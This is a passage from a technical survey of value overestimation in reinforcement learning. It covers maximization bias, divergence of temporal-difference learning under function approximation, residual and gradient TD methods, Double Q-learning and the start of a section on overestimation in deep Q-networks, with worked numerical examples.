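Inflated values can resemble optimism in the face of uncertainty, a technique that gives a bonus to actions the agent knows little about so that it tries them. The bonus normally disappears as the agent gains experience. Van Hasselt and colleagues stress that maximization bias arises from the updates themselves, so the agent becomes overoptimistic about actions it has already tried. Trying an inflated action again doesn't correct its value if the new target contains the same bias. Lee and colleagues add that an agent that mostly follows its highest estimates will explore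 less effectively, because it will favor the actions with the largest bias.

Some bias may still be useful early in training. Omura and colleagues found that simulated robots chose more varied actions early on when their targets were closer to a maximum. The robots did best when the targets started near the maximum and gradually shifted to the average, which kept early learning faster and removed most of the bias later.

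### When learning should fail

Thrun and Schwartz used the bias to predict when Q-learning would fail to find the best policy. They considered tasks with deterministic actions in which the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. Correct values rise with each step along the best path, from γ^L at the start of a path of length L to 1 at the last action. If a state has a higher estimated value than the next state on the path, an action that leaves the agent in place can look better than a step forward.

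Their first theorem assumes that the largest possible bias occurs at every step of the path, so each value is γ times the sum of the next value and c. Learning should fail if γ is above 1/(1 + c), because the values then increase with distance from the goal. For five actions and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9375. At γ = 0.95, the values rise from 1 to 1.013 to 1.026 with each step back from the goal, and approach 1.27. The theorem's condition holds exactly when the steady phantom value, γc/(1 − γ), exceeds the reward at the goal.

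At γ = 0.9 the order of the values is correct, but they fall towards 0.6 with distance from the goal instead of towards 0. The differences between neighboring states are only 40% of their true size, so smaller additional errors can reverse them.

The other two theorems assume that the agent has learned every value on the path correctly except the one at the start, which is too high by γc. The start then has a higher value than the next state if γ^(L−1) − γ^L is less than γc. This can happen when γ is low, because all values far from the goal are close to zero, or when γ is high, because neighboring values are almost the same. For five actions and ε = 0.1, γ must be between 0.52 and 0.91 for a path of length 5 and between 0.82 and 0.85 for a path of length 7. No discount factor works for longer paths.

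With the best discount factor for each path length, the error ε must be below 0.00943 for a path of 60 steps and five actions, which is less than 1% of the reward at the goal. For 1,000 steps, it must be below 0.00055.

These two theorems set stricter limits than the first, although they assume that almost all values are correct. Uneven excess does more damage here than a larger excess that affects the whole path. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, an agent with one inflated value among correct ones should fail at a path length of 6, while an agent that inflates every value on the path keeps them in the right order at any length.

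All three results predict average values under assumptions chosen to be unfavorable, so they do not show that every run will fail. Real tasks often have a clearly best action in many states, which reduces the bias, and an agent can sometimes choose correctly even when its value estimates put two states on its path in the wrong order.

### The robot experiment

Thrun and Schwartz tested their predictions on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal from any starting position without hitting an obstacle. Its sensors gave the distance and direction of the goal and the obstacle. It could take five actions, and it received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. Thrun and Schwartz tried six ways of approximating the values, with a separate approximator for each action. One stored examples and interpolated between them, and the other five were neural networks with different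 kinds of units.

The method that stored examples performed best. Thrun and Schwartz tested it with twelve discount factors from 0.1 to 0.98, measuring success from twenty new starting positions and averaging over eight runs. It failed completely at 0.98. At their best settings, two of the networks performed almost as well as the method that stored examples. Another had mediocre results over a small range of discount factors, and two did no better than chance.

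In the mediocre network, the learned values were frequently 10 or more above their targets. No return in this task can exceed 1, so at least 9 of any value above 10 was phantom value. This network had linear output units, which can produce numbers of any size. One of the two networks that did well had the same kind of hidden units but sigmoidal outputs, which have a fixed range. That limit may have protected it from phantom value, although the experiment did not test this separately.

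The inflated values are strong evidence that networks can learn value far beyond any available reward, but weaker evidence that maximization bias was the only cause. With five actions, the formula γc/(1 − γ) reaches 10 at γ = 0.98 if ε is about 0.31. At γ = 0.9, reaching 10 requires an ε of about 1.7, which is larger than the reward. A poorly trained network could make errors that large, but some other process could also have made the values grow. The cause of the failure at γ = 0.98 is similarly uncertain, because learning also takes longer at high discount factors and the learning curves covered only about 300 episodes.

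More recently, Wagenbach and Sabatelli measured the effect of the discount factor directly. On the nine-square grid with random rewards, they reduced γ from 0.95 to 0.6, and the overestimation of the starting square's value fell from 14.4 to 1.25, a factor of about 11.5. The multiplier γ/(1 − γ) falls by a similar factor, 12.7, although the task does not meet the other assumptions behind the formula. In the pole-balancing task, lowering γ from 0.999 to 0.97 reduced the overestimation from 1,459 to 3.5 without hurting performance. The overestimation fell by a factor of about 420 and the multiplier by a factor of only 31, so the errors in the network's estimates must have changed too. Wagenbach and Sabatelli caution that a lower discount factor can also prevent an agent from learning the best policy, because distant rewards then count for too little.

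### The first proposed remedies

Thrun and Schwartz suggested several ways to reduce the bias, including targets that contain more actual rewards before the first estimate. The double estimator, which separates the choice of an action from the estimate of its value, came later.

One suggestion was to replace discounting with a fixed penalty for every step. The values of neighboring states would then differ by a constant amount, instead of getting closer together far from the goal. But taking the maximum would still add c at every step, so the penalty would have to be larger than c to keep the states in order.

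Another remedy was to subtract the expected bias from each target. In the task with five worthless actions, subtracting γc = 0.063 per step would cancel the bias exactly and bring all values back to zero. But the designer would have to know the size of the errors and how close the actions are in value. If the estimates were exact, the same subtraction would push the values down to −1.27.

They also proposed training the approximator to give low values where it has little data, for example by adding artificial examples with low targets. This reduces the risk of overestimation but increases the risk of underestimation, so whether it helps depends on which error does more harm in the task.

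## How generalization makes value grow where every reward is zero (1995–1997)

Maximization bias requires errors in the estimates and a choice between actions. In the mid-1990s, researchers found that value estimates can grow without limit without requiring either, even on tasks where every reward is zero. Generalization causes this growth. When states share weights, an update that raises one state's estimate can raise the estimate used to compute the update's target by even more.

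### Two states and one weight

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, gave the smallest example. The agent moves from a first state to a second and then stays in the second forever. It has no choices to make, nothing is random, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The approximator has a single weight w and describes each state by one number, called a feature, which is 1 for the first state and 2 for the second:

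V(s₁) = w, V(s₂) = 2w

Setting w to 0 would give both values exactly.

With function approximation, TD learning changes a weight in proportion to two things: the TD error, which is the target minus the estimate, and the amount by which the estimate changes when the weight does. For the first state the target is 0 + γ × 2w and the estimate is w, so the update is

w ← w + α(2γw − w) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] w

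If the agent updates only the first state, w grows whenever γ is above 1/2. At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, so a weight of 1 grows to 2.2 after 10 updates, 47 after 50 and about 2,200 after 100. By then the estimate for the second state is about 4,400, and both states' estimates are entirely phantom value because every reward is zero.

Each update moves the estimate towards its target. The first raises w from 1 to 1.08, when the target is 1.8. But the target also depends on w, so it rises to 1.944, and the gap widens from 0.8 to 0.864. A feedback loop in which raising an estimate raises its target by at least as much is called self-excitation.

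This cannot happen with a table. If the two states had separate entries of 1 and 2, updates to the first would raise it no higher than 1.8. The step-size conditions of the 1992 convergence theorem do not prevent the growth either. With a step size of 1/n, w reaches about 43 after 100 updates and keeps growing. The conditions require the step sizes to have an infinite sum, which erases the initial value of a table entry but here multiplies the initial value of w without limit.

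Negative weights grow in magnitude the same way, so a weight of −1 would fall to −2,200. A weight of exactly 0 stays at 0, but *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), which uses the same example, calls this a repelling equilibrium, meaning that weights near 0 move away from it. For example, a weight of 0.001 reaches 1 after 90 updates.

Updating the second state lowers w. Its target is 2γw and its estimate is 2w, and the estimate changes by 2 for each unit of w, so w changes by −4α(1 − γ)w. If the agent updates both states equally often, the two changes add up to α(6γ − 5)w, so w still grows for any γ above 5/6. At γ = 0.9 the growth is much slower, and 100 alternating updates raise w from 1 to about 6.

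Tsitsiklis and Van Roy did not use small steps at all. In each round they computed both targets and chose the new weight w′ that fitted them best, by minimizing

(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)²

The solution is w′ = (6/5)γw, which has the same threshold of 5/6. At γ = 0.9 and w = 1, both targets are 1.8. The best fit is w′ = 1.08, which puts the first state below its target, at 1.08, and the second above it, at 2.16. Both values are larger than before, and the next round starts from them.

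### Baird's counterexample

A counterexample that Leemon Baird had already published in 1995 shows that this failure does not depend on the approximator having only one weight for two states. The version now in common use has seven states, and every reward is zero. One action leads to the seventh state, and the second leads to one of the first six at random. The agent takes the second action six times out of seven, so it visits and updates all seven states equally often. The policy it evaluates, however, always moves to the seventh state.

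The estimated value of state i is 2wᵢ + w₈ for the first six states and w₇ + 2w₈ for the seventh. These eight weights can represent any set of seven values, and infinitely many settings give the correct value of 0 for every state.

Suppose w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1, so the first six states have a value of 3 and the seventh has a value of 12. At γ = 0.99, every target is 11.88. One round of averaged updates with a step size of 0.01 raises the first six estimates to about 3.13. It also raises w₈, which counts double in the seventh state, so that state's estimate rises to about 12.15 even though its target was below 12. This raises every target, and further rounds drive the values to infinity. With small steps, this happens for any γ above 15/17, or about 0.88.

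The two examples diverge for different reasons. In Baird's task, the values diverge because small steps spread through the shared weight. A method that fitted all seven targets exactly in each round would behave like a table and converge. In the two-state task, even the best possible fit diverges, because no weight matches both targets. So neither adding weights nor improving the fit is enough by itself to prevent divergence.

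### Why on-policy updates stop the growth

Richard Sutton pointed out to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that their example no longer diverges if the agent updates states as it visits them. An agent that follows the task leaves the first state once and then remains in the second. At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, an update in the first state multiplies w by 1.08, and each update in the second multiplies it by 0.96. One move followed by ten steps in the second state multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.96¹⁰, or 0.72. Preventing growth takes two updates of the second state for each update of the first at γ = 0.9, and about 24 at γ = 0.99.

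Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved this observation in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*. TD learning converges with probability 1 if the agent follows a fixed policy, updates the states it passes through, and uses a linear approximator, which estimates value as a weighted sum of features.

With no rewards, each target is the discounted estimate for the next state. On a long run, every state the agent enters is also the state it leaves on the next step, so the estimates for the next states have the same average square as the estimates for the current states. Discounting then makes the targets smaller on average. But when the agent updates only the first of the two states, the average square is w² for the current state and 4w² for the next one, which more than offsets the discount.

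The 1997 theorem also bounds the remaining error at 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the approximator could achieve, with each state weighted by how often the agent visits it. In a task without reward, a linear approximator can achieve zero error by setting its weights to zero, so no phantom value remains. With rewards, the bound at γ = 0.99 is 100 times the smallest achievable error, so a good deal of phantom value could remain.

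Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also proved a converse. For any sampling frequencies fixed independently of how the agent moves, there is a zero-reward task and a linear approximator for which TD learning can diverge.

The theorem assumes a fixed policy, but most agents change their policy as their estimates change. Gordon proved a weaker guarantee for SARSA in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*. SARSA's weights may oscillate forever, but they stay within a bounded region.

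### The deadly triad

In the two-state task, learning is unstable only when function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning are all present. The calculations in the table start with w = 1, or with separate entries of 1 and 2, and use γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1.

| What the agent does | Estimate for the first state after 100 updates |
|---|---|
| Combines all three, updating only the first state | 2,200 |
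| Stores the two values in separate table entries | 1.8 |
| Uses the observed return of 0 as the target | 0.00003 |
| Updates on-policy, with ten steps in the second state after each move | 0.05 |

The table entry of 1.8 is still phantom value. It persists because the agent never updates the second state, but it can't grow.

An agent can also reduce its bootstrapping without giving it up entirely. If the target contains n rewards before the first estimate, raising w by 1 raises the target by 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, this increase first falls below 1 at n = 7, so w then shrinks even if the agent updates only the first state.

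Target networks only slow the divergence in this example, as van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. If the agent copies the weight w into the target network every 100 updates, w grows by a factor of 1.8 per copy and passes 2,000 after about 1,300 updates. Rawat describes a 2023 proof that copying infrequently enough can stabilize off-policy learning, even with nonlinear networks. This result cannot hold for every task, because copying less often in the two-state example only brings the growth factor closer to 1.8.

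On-policy learning reliably prevents divergence only with linear approximators. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear one that diverges on-policy, again with zero rewards. Their task has three states, and changing a single weight moves the three value estimates along an outward spiral. The Bellman equation turns the current estimates into targets that are closer to zero but rotated relative to the spiral. The point on the spiral nearest these targets is further out than the current estimates, so each update increases the values. In their 1997 paper, they call the example "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether ordinary neural networks can fail this way.

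Extra flexibility can also help. Van Hasselt and colleagues added a second learnable number, u, to the two-state task:

V(s₁) = w(1 + u), V(s₂) = w(2 + u)

With u fixed at 0, this is the original example, and updating both states equally often makes the values diverge. When the agent learns both numbers, the values first grow as if diverging and then return to zero.

This happens because, at γ = 0.9, w grows while u is below about 2.35 and shrinks once u is above it. u rises towards 3 at a speed proportional to w², so the larger the false values become, the faster u moves into the range where they shrink. Starting from w = 1 and u = 0 with very small steps, the estimate for the second state rises from 2 to about 11 and then falls to 0, while u ends near 2.9. The features are then about 3.9 and 4.9, so raising the first state's estimate by 1 through w raises the second's by only about 1.26,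 instead of the initial 2. Van Hasselt and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in deep Q-networks trained on Atari games.

### Residual gradients

Murphy traces these failures to the fact that bootstrapping methods usually do not minimize any fixed objective. Ordinary TD learning treats the target as a constant and adjusts only the estimate, which is why researchers call it a semi-gradient method. Baird's remedy, the residual gradient, takes into account that the target moves too. It reduces the squared TD error by adjusting both sides:

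w ← w + αδ [ ∇V(s) − γ∇V(s′) ]

Here δ is the TD error and ∇V is how much an estimate changes per unit change in each weight. In the two-state task, δ is (2γ − 1)w and the bracketed term is 1 − 2γ, so w changes by −α(2γ − 1)²w. At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, 100 updates of the first state reduce w from 1 to 0.0013. According to *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019), residual gradients converge to a local minimum under mild conditions, even with nonlinear approximators and off-policy data.

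Residual updates are often slow, however. For the single looping state with no reward, a residual update multiplies the value by 1 − α(1 − γ)², while an ordinary update multiplies it by 1 − α(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95 and α = 0.1, 78% of an initial false value remains after 1,000 residual updates, compared with 0.7% after 1,000 ordinary ones.

Residual gradients can also create phantom value, even when values are stored in a table. Suppose state A leads with equal probability to B or C, and the episode ends after either one, with a reward of 1 from B and none from C. Without discounting, the true values of A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 0. Residual updates from single transitions settle at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, so C has a phantom value of 0.25. These estimates halve the mean squared TD error, from 1/8 to 1/16, because they reduce the unavoidable error on the step out of A.

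To avoid this error, the agent needs two independent samples of the state that follows A, one for each place where the next state appears in the update. A simulator that can return to A provides both, but ordinary experience provides only one. Baird also proposed residual algorithms, which mix the two kinds of update to combine the speed of ordinary TD learning with the stability of the residual gradient.

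### Gradient temporal-difference methods

Sutton and colleagues developed a different objective in 2008 and 2009. The Bellman error of a state is the average TD error there. An approximator with few weights cannot bring it to zero in every state, so gradient TD methods minimize only the part that a change of weights could remove, the projected Bellman error. They avoid the need for two samples by learning a second set of weights, v, that predicts the TD error from the features. For a linear approximator with features x(s), the variant called TDC uses the update

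w ← w + α [ δx(s) − γx(s′)(v · x(s)) ]

The first term is ordinary TD learning. The second corrects for the update's effect on the next state's estimate. In the two-state task at γ = 0.9, the ordinary term raises w by 0.8αw. Once v has learned to predict the TD error of 0.8w, the correction lowers w by 1.8 × 0.8αw = 1.44αw, so w shrinks. If v starts at zero, w grows at first and shrinks only once the correction exceeds the ordinary term. In the task with A, B and C, the method finds the correct values.

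Gradient TD methods converge off-policy with linear approximators, but they need roughly twice the computation and a second step size. The theory for neural networks is less complete. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) extends TDC to a two-layer network and reports finding no earlier convergence analysis of TDC with neural networks, although related methods for nonlinear approximators date back to 2009.

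*The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) ranks gradient TD and emphatic TD as the two most important solutions for evaluating a fixed policy. Emphatic TD keeps the ordinary update but weights states differently to restore the stability of on-policy learning. It needs some data from every state that matters, because no weighting can supply the missing updates if the agent never records a step from the second state.

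Neither residual nor gradient TD methods became standard in deep reinforcement learning. *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most algorithms, including DQN and the widely used SAC and PPO, still use semi-gradients. One likely reason is that DQN worked even though it combined all three members of the triad, so programmers had little incentive to accept slower or more complicated updates.

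### Normalized networks

More recent work keeps the semi-gradient and changes the network. One simple measure, ℓ2 regularization, subtracts a fraction η of every weight at each update, scaled by the step size. In the two-state task with γ = 0.9, any η above 0.8 stops the growth. An η this large would also shrink correct values far too much. A table entry for a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step should be 10, but with η = 0.8 it would settle at 1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 1.1.

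Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, combined ℓ2 regularization with layer normalization, which rescales a hidden layer's outputs to a standard range for each input. Layer normalization is roughly like rescaling both features in the two-state task to 1. Updating the first state would then change its target by only γ times as much as its estimate, so w would shrink.

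Gallici and colleagues split the condition for stability into two parts. The first concerns off-policy data and compares how strongly a change in the weights affects the next state's estimate and the current state's. The second concerns the network's curvature and disappears when the approximator is linear. These parts match the separate failures that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy found. Gallici and colleagues proved that a network with both kinds of regularization can satisfy both parts, so that TD learning converges off-policy without a target network or a replay buffer. The proof assumes bounded weights, smooth activation functions and step sizes that meet the same two conditions as the 1992 theorem.

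Gallici and colleagues also built PQN, a regularized Q-learning agent that converged on Baird's counterexample, where unregularized versions failed. On Atari games it was competitive with Rainbow, a more complicated descendant of DQN. But the theorem guarantees only that the weights approach a fixed point of the TD update. They point out that the estimates there can still differ from the true values, so a network that no longer diverges may still settle on estimates that include phantom value.

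## The double estimator and Double Q-learning (2006–2010)

Stable updates do not remove maximization bias, which affects even exact tables. Hado van Hasselt introduced the best-known correction, Double Q-learning, in 2010. He drew on decision analysis, where researchers had recently named the same bias.

### The optimizer's curse and the winner's curse

Decision analysts estimate the value of several options, such as ways to develop an oil field, and recommend the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who follow this advice will be disappointed on average, even if each estimate is unbiased (right on average). *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and the estimates have bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 1.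 The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten.

Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that works for any error distribution. The chosen option, i, has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, j, and a true value no higher than j's. The overestimate for i is therefore at least as large as the overestimate for j. Since the overestimate for j averages zero, the overestimate for i averages at least zero.

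Disappointment is the gap between the estimate and the true value of the chosen option, so not all of it is phantom value. Suppose the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1. Smith and Winkler first printed an average disappointment of 0.22 because of a simulation error, then corrected it to 0.54 in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The highest estimate averages about 1.22 and the best option is worth 1, so only 0.22 of the disappointment is value that no choice could deliver. Its match with the figure first printed is a coincidence. The other 0.32 is value that a better choice would have obtained.

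Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. This removes the disappointment on average if the assumed probabilities are right, but Ben-Haim questions how an analyst would obtain them.

In 2007, the statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues independently reached similar results for decision trees in which chance events alternate with choices. As Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse*, an average of averages is an average and a maximum of maxima is a maximum, but a mixture of the two does not simplify. Q-learning involves the same mixture because it averages over next states and maximizes over actions.

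The winner's curse is the corresponding problem in competitive bidding, and petroleum engineers were writing about it by 1971. Suppose a job would cost any of ten firms $10 million, and each firm bids its own unbiased estimate of the cost. If the errors in the estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1 million, the lowest bid averages $8.46 million. The winner loses about $1.5 million on average, because the winning firm has usually underestimated the cost.

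### Choosing with one set of estimates and valuing with another

Van Hasselt described the bias as an overlooked aspect of Q-learning. His 2010 paper cites Smith and Winkler but not Thrun and Schwartz, who had analyzed the same bias in 1993. Thrun and Schwartz studied errors from neural networks, while van Hasselt studied errors from random rewards and transitions, which occur even when the values are stored in a table.

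Van Hasselt's solution, the double estimator, randomly divides the samples for each option i into two sets, A and B, and averages each set to get two independent estimates, μᴬᵢ and μᴮᵢ. It selects the option with the highest A estimate, a∗, and uses that option's B estimate, μᴮₐ∗, as the estimate of the highest true value. An option may be selected because of lucky samples in A, but those samples do not affect its B estimate.

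Van Hasselt (2011), in *Insights in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with two dice. Each die averages 3.5, but the higher of two rolls averages about 4.47. If a player rolls both dice, picks the one with the higher number and rolls it again, the new roll averages 3.5.

The double estimator is not always unbiased, though. Van Hasselt proved that its expected value never exceeds the highest true value:

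E[ μᴮ(a∗) ] ≤ maxᵢ E[ Xᵢ ]

Here Xᵢ is a random sample of option i's value. To prove this, let pᵢ be the probability that option i has the highest A estimate. The B estimates are independent of the A estimates, so the B estimate for option i averages E[Xᵢ] whether or not i was the choice. It follows that

E[ μᴮ(a∗) ] = p₁E[X₁] + p₂E[X₂] + … + p_M E[X_M]

The probabilities add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the true values, and a weighted average cannot exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest true value only if an inferior option never has the highest A estimate. In particular, the double estimator is unbiased when all options have the same true value, which is the worst case for the ordinary maximum.

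The bias is negative if an inferior option can have the highest A estimate. If one of the two dice is replaced with a die that always shows six, the ordinary maximum of the two rolls is always 6, which is correct. The double estimator picks the normal die with probability 1/12, when that die also shows six and wins the tie-break. The double estimator's average is therefore 11/12 × 6 + 1/12 × 3.5, or about 5.79.

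Mannor and colleagues had proposed a similar idea in 2007, splitting the data of agents that learn a model of their task. According to van Hasselt, they claimed that the split removes the bias, but the lemma shows that it can replace a positive bias with a negative one.

To compare the two methods, van Hasselt looked for the arrangement of true values that produces the largest bias in each. The table shows simulated results for bell-curve errors, in units of their standard deviation:

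| Options | Largest bias of the ordinary maximum | Largest bias of the double estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.57 | −0.24 |
| 10 | +1.55 | −0.74 |
| 100 | +2.51 | −1.32 |

This comparison favors the double estimator, because each of its two sets had as many samples as the ordinary maximum used in total. Splitting a fixed number of samples in half multiplies the standard deviation of each estimate by √2. For ten options, the largest negative bias would then be about 1.04, still smaller than 1.55.

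### The algorithm and its convergence

Double Q-learning keeps two tables of action values, Qᴬ and Qᴮ, and works as follows:

1. Set initial values for both tables and start in some state s.
2. Choose an action a with the help of both tables, for example by averaging their entries and usually taking the action with the highest average.
3. Take the action and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
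4. Choose at random which table to update.
5. To update Qᴬ, find the action a∗ with the highest value in Qᴬ(s′, ·), and set Qᴬ(s, a) ← Qᴬ(s, a) + α [ r + γQᴮ(s′, a∗) − Qᴬ(s, a) ].
6. To update Qᴮ, find the action b∗ with the highest value in Qᴮ(s′, ·), and set Qᴮ(s, a) ← Qᴮ(s, a) + α [ r + γQᴬ(s′, b∗) − Qᴮ(s, a) ].
7. Move to s′ and continue from step 2.

In step 5, ordinary Q-learning would use Qᴬ(s′, a∗), the highest entry for s′ in the table being updated. Double Q-learning uses the other table's entry for the same state and action instead. Keeping two tables doubles the memory but not the computation per step, because the agent updates only one table at each step. The agent still uses all its experience when it chooses actions, because it consults both tables.

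In the earlier task with five worthless actions, fresh errors raised every target by an average of 0.063, and the stored values settled at 1.27. Suppose instead that both tables hold the value q for every action and that the agent reads them with independent errors. It selects an action using one table and reads that action's value from the other, where the error averages zero. The average target is therefore 0.95q, and the stored values shrink to zero.

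In practice, the errors in the two tables are not fully independent. Van Hasselt treats the other table's entry as unbiased because it comes from different experiences, but each table's targets also use values from the other. Averaging the two tables inside the target would be worse. Van Hasselt warns that the tables would become equal and the method would revert to something like Q-learning.

Both tables converge to Q∗ with probability 1 under nearly the same conditions as in the 1992 theorem for Q-learning. However, both tables must receive infinitely many updates, and the rewards need only a finite variance, not a fixed upper limit.

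The proof splits the target for Qᴬ into two parts:

r + γQᴮ(s′, a∗) = [ r + γQᴬ(s′, a∗) ] + γ [ Qᴮ(s′, a∗) − Qᴬ(s′, a∗) ]

The first bracket is the ordinary Q-learning target, so Qᴬ converges if the gap between the tables disappears. Each table is equally likely to be updated, so the average new gap for an entry is (1 − α/2) times the old gap plus α/2 times another quantity. Van Hasselt shows that this quantity is never larger than γ times the largest gap in the tables. The gap therefore shrinks to zero, much as an unsupported initial value does.

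Q-learning also converges under these conditions, so the advantage of Double Q-learning is in its behavior before convergence. The theorem does not cover the persistent errors of neural networks, and with neural networks the double estimator can have false fixed points of its own.

### Roulette

Van Hasselt tested both methods on American roulette, which has 38 numbers. The agent can choose among 170 bets of $1, each of which leads back to the same state, or walk away, which gives $0 and ends the episode. Almost every bet returns an average of 36/38 of a dollar, a loss of about 5.3 cents, and the one exception loses an average of 7.9 cents. The simulation ignores how much money the player has and uses a discount factor of 0.95. The learner updates all 171 actions in each round.

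After 100,000 rounds, Q-learning assigned every bet a phantom value of $22.63 to $22.67 with a step size of 1/n, and $9.58 to $9.64 with a step size of n^(−0.8).

It begins when a bet on a single number wins in the first round. The bet pays $36, for a reward of $35 after the $1 stake. Because the first step size is 1, its entry becomes 35, while the entries of losing bets become −1. In the second round, the target for every bet is its reward plus 33.25 (0.95 × 35). A bet that loses again has a target of 32.25, and with a step size of 1/2 its entry rises from −1 to 15.63, so the agent values it at more than $15 after two losses.

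With a step size of 1/n, each entry equals the bet's own average reward plus 0.95 times the average of the highest entries in all earlier rounds. By round 100,000, the average reward of almost every bet is close to −5 cents. The second part, about $22.70, is the same for all bets, so their estimates differ by only four cents. Dividing $22.70 by 0.95 shows that the highest entry averaged about $23.90 over the whole experiment.

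Values decay slowly under 1/n, so much of the early luck remains. In a loop without rewards, a value of $35 after the first round would fade to about $20 by round 100,000. With n^(−0.8), it would fade to less than $4. The first round can therefore account for most of the $22.65 but less than half of the $9.60. The rest built up later, as taking the maximum kept turning noise in the entries into new false value.

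A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, would keep betting and lose about $5.26 per hundred bets. It correctly values walking away at $0 but values every bet higher. Even without further noise, the estimates for the bets would take about 10³² rounds to fall below zero with a learning rate of 1/n, or 2.7 million rounds with n^(−0.8).

Double Q-learning came close to the true values much sooner and did not significantly underestimate them. This fits the lemma, because the actions are almost equally good and picking an inferior one costs only a few cents.

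Van Hasselt concedes that a programmer would normally treat roulette as a series of separate bets, with no next state and no discounting. But a similar loop could be part of a larger task, and Q-learning would have trouble leaving that loop too. A programmer who saw only the poor overall result might struggle to find the cause.

### Better policies without much better values

The second experiment used the nine-square grid with random rewards that Wagenbach and Sabatelli later adopted. The best route takes five actions and earns an average of 0.2 per step, and the best action at the start has a true value of about 0.36.

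Over 10,000 steps, Double Q-learning earned clearly higher rewards than Q-learning, but its estimate for the start did not come much closer to 0.36. Van Hasselt's thesis explains this by the direction of the errors. When an agent moves into a wall, it stays where it is and receives another random reward, so a corner works much like the roulette table. Q-learning often overestimated the value of such moves and therefore repeated them. Once it had learned that one corner was worth less than it had estimated, it could make the same mistake at other walls.

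Underestimation has the opposite effect. When the agent underestimates an action it often chooses, it has a reason to try others, and in a small grid it soon finds the goal. An overestimate and an underestimate of the same size can therefore lead to very different behavior. Only the overestimate contains phantom value, and in this task it was the more harmful error.

The exploration rule helped Q-learning here, because the agent tried overestimated actions more often and so had more chances to correct their values. In preliminary tests with higher discount factors, Q-learning did even worse, while Double Q-learning was almost unaffected.

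### A task with two states

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018) isolates the bias in a smaller task. The agent starts in state A and can go right, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, or left, which leads to state B with a reward of 0. State B has many actions, each of which ends the episode with a random reward with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. Going left therefore has an expected return of −0.1, so the agent should always go right.

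Both methods start with estimates of zero and use a step size of 0.1 and no discounting. The agent takes a random action 10% of the time, so it goes left in at least 5% of episodes. On average over 10,000 runs, Q-learning at first strongly favored going left. Even late in training, it still went left in about 10% of episodes, compared with the 5% minimum. Maximization bias had almost no effect on Double Q-learning.

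Suppose B has ten actions and the agent has tried each of them once. Each estimate is then a tenth of one random reward, with a mean of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate averages −0.01 + 0.154, or about 0.14, by Smith and Winkler's figure for ten options. Going left then has a positive target, although no policy gains anything by it on average. The constant step size keeps this bias from disappearing with experience.

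### Where ordinary Q-learning does better

Double Q-learning performs worse when one action is better than the others but noise can hide the difference. Van Hasselt's thesis gives an example with two actions in one state. One action's reward is uniformly distributed between −4 and 2, and the other's between −2 and 4, so the better action has an expected reward of 1. With a single sample per estimate, the ordinary maximum averages about 1.30. The double estimator picks the worse action 22% of the time and averages 0.56.

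In a simulation of this task, Q-learning only mildly overestimated the value of the preceding action and was more accurate than Double Q-learning. Q-learning was also more accurate when the two rewards were always −1 and 1. Even without noise, Double Q-learning's target can be too low, because one table's entry for the good action can still be zero after the other table has learned that action's value.

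Still, van Hasselt found no task in which Q-learning beat Double Q-learning by as much as Double Q-learning beat it in roulette or on the grid. In his thesis, he suggests reducing the underestimation by keeping more than two tables, much as statisticians divide data into many parts for cross-validation. The agent could then use more of the data to choose an action and would pick an inferior one less often, but each step would take more computation.

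### Bias and optimism

Van Hasselt uses roulette to distinguish this bias from the deliberate optimism that encourages exploration. The initial estimate of $0 was already optimistic, because every bet loses money on average. An agent with reasonable optimism would have tried the bets, lowered their values and left the table. Q-learning instead raised its estimates and kept them high through 100,000 updates of every bet.

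An agent can combine Double Q-learning with optimistic exploration. The programmer sets high initial values in both tables, so the agent favors actions with few updates. These values fall as the agent gains experience, and the double estimator keeps maximization bias from raising them again.

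## Overestimation and multi-step targets in deep Q-networks (2015–2026)

Van Hasselt's 2010 experiments used problems small enough to store every value estimate in a table. By 2015, deep Q-networks (DQN) were learning Atari games from screen images, and it was unclear whether maximization bias mattered at that scale. Van Hasselt, Arthur Guez and David Silver compared the networks' predictions with the rewards the networks then collected. The predictions were too high in all 49 games tested, and a small change to the learning target reduced the error and raised the score in most games.

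### Predicted and actual returns

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN on each game for 200 million frames, which took about a week. At regular intervals, they ran the agent for 125,000 evaluation steps and averaged its highest action-value estimate across the states it visited. After training, they ran the best policy for several episodes and averaged the discounted return it collected from each visited state onward. If the estimates were unbiased, the two averages would match at the end of training.

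Across six games, with six training runs per game, DQN's predictions consistently ended above the actual returns, sometimes far above. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the predictions grew so large that they were plotted on a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores fell when the overestimation began.

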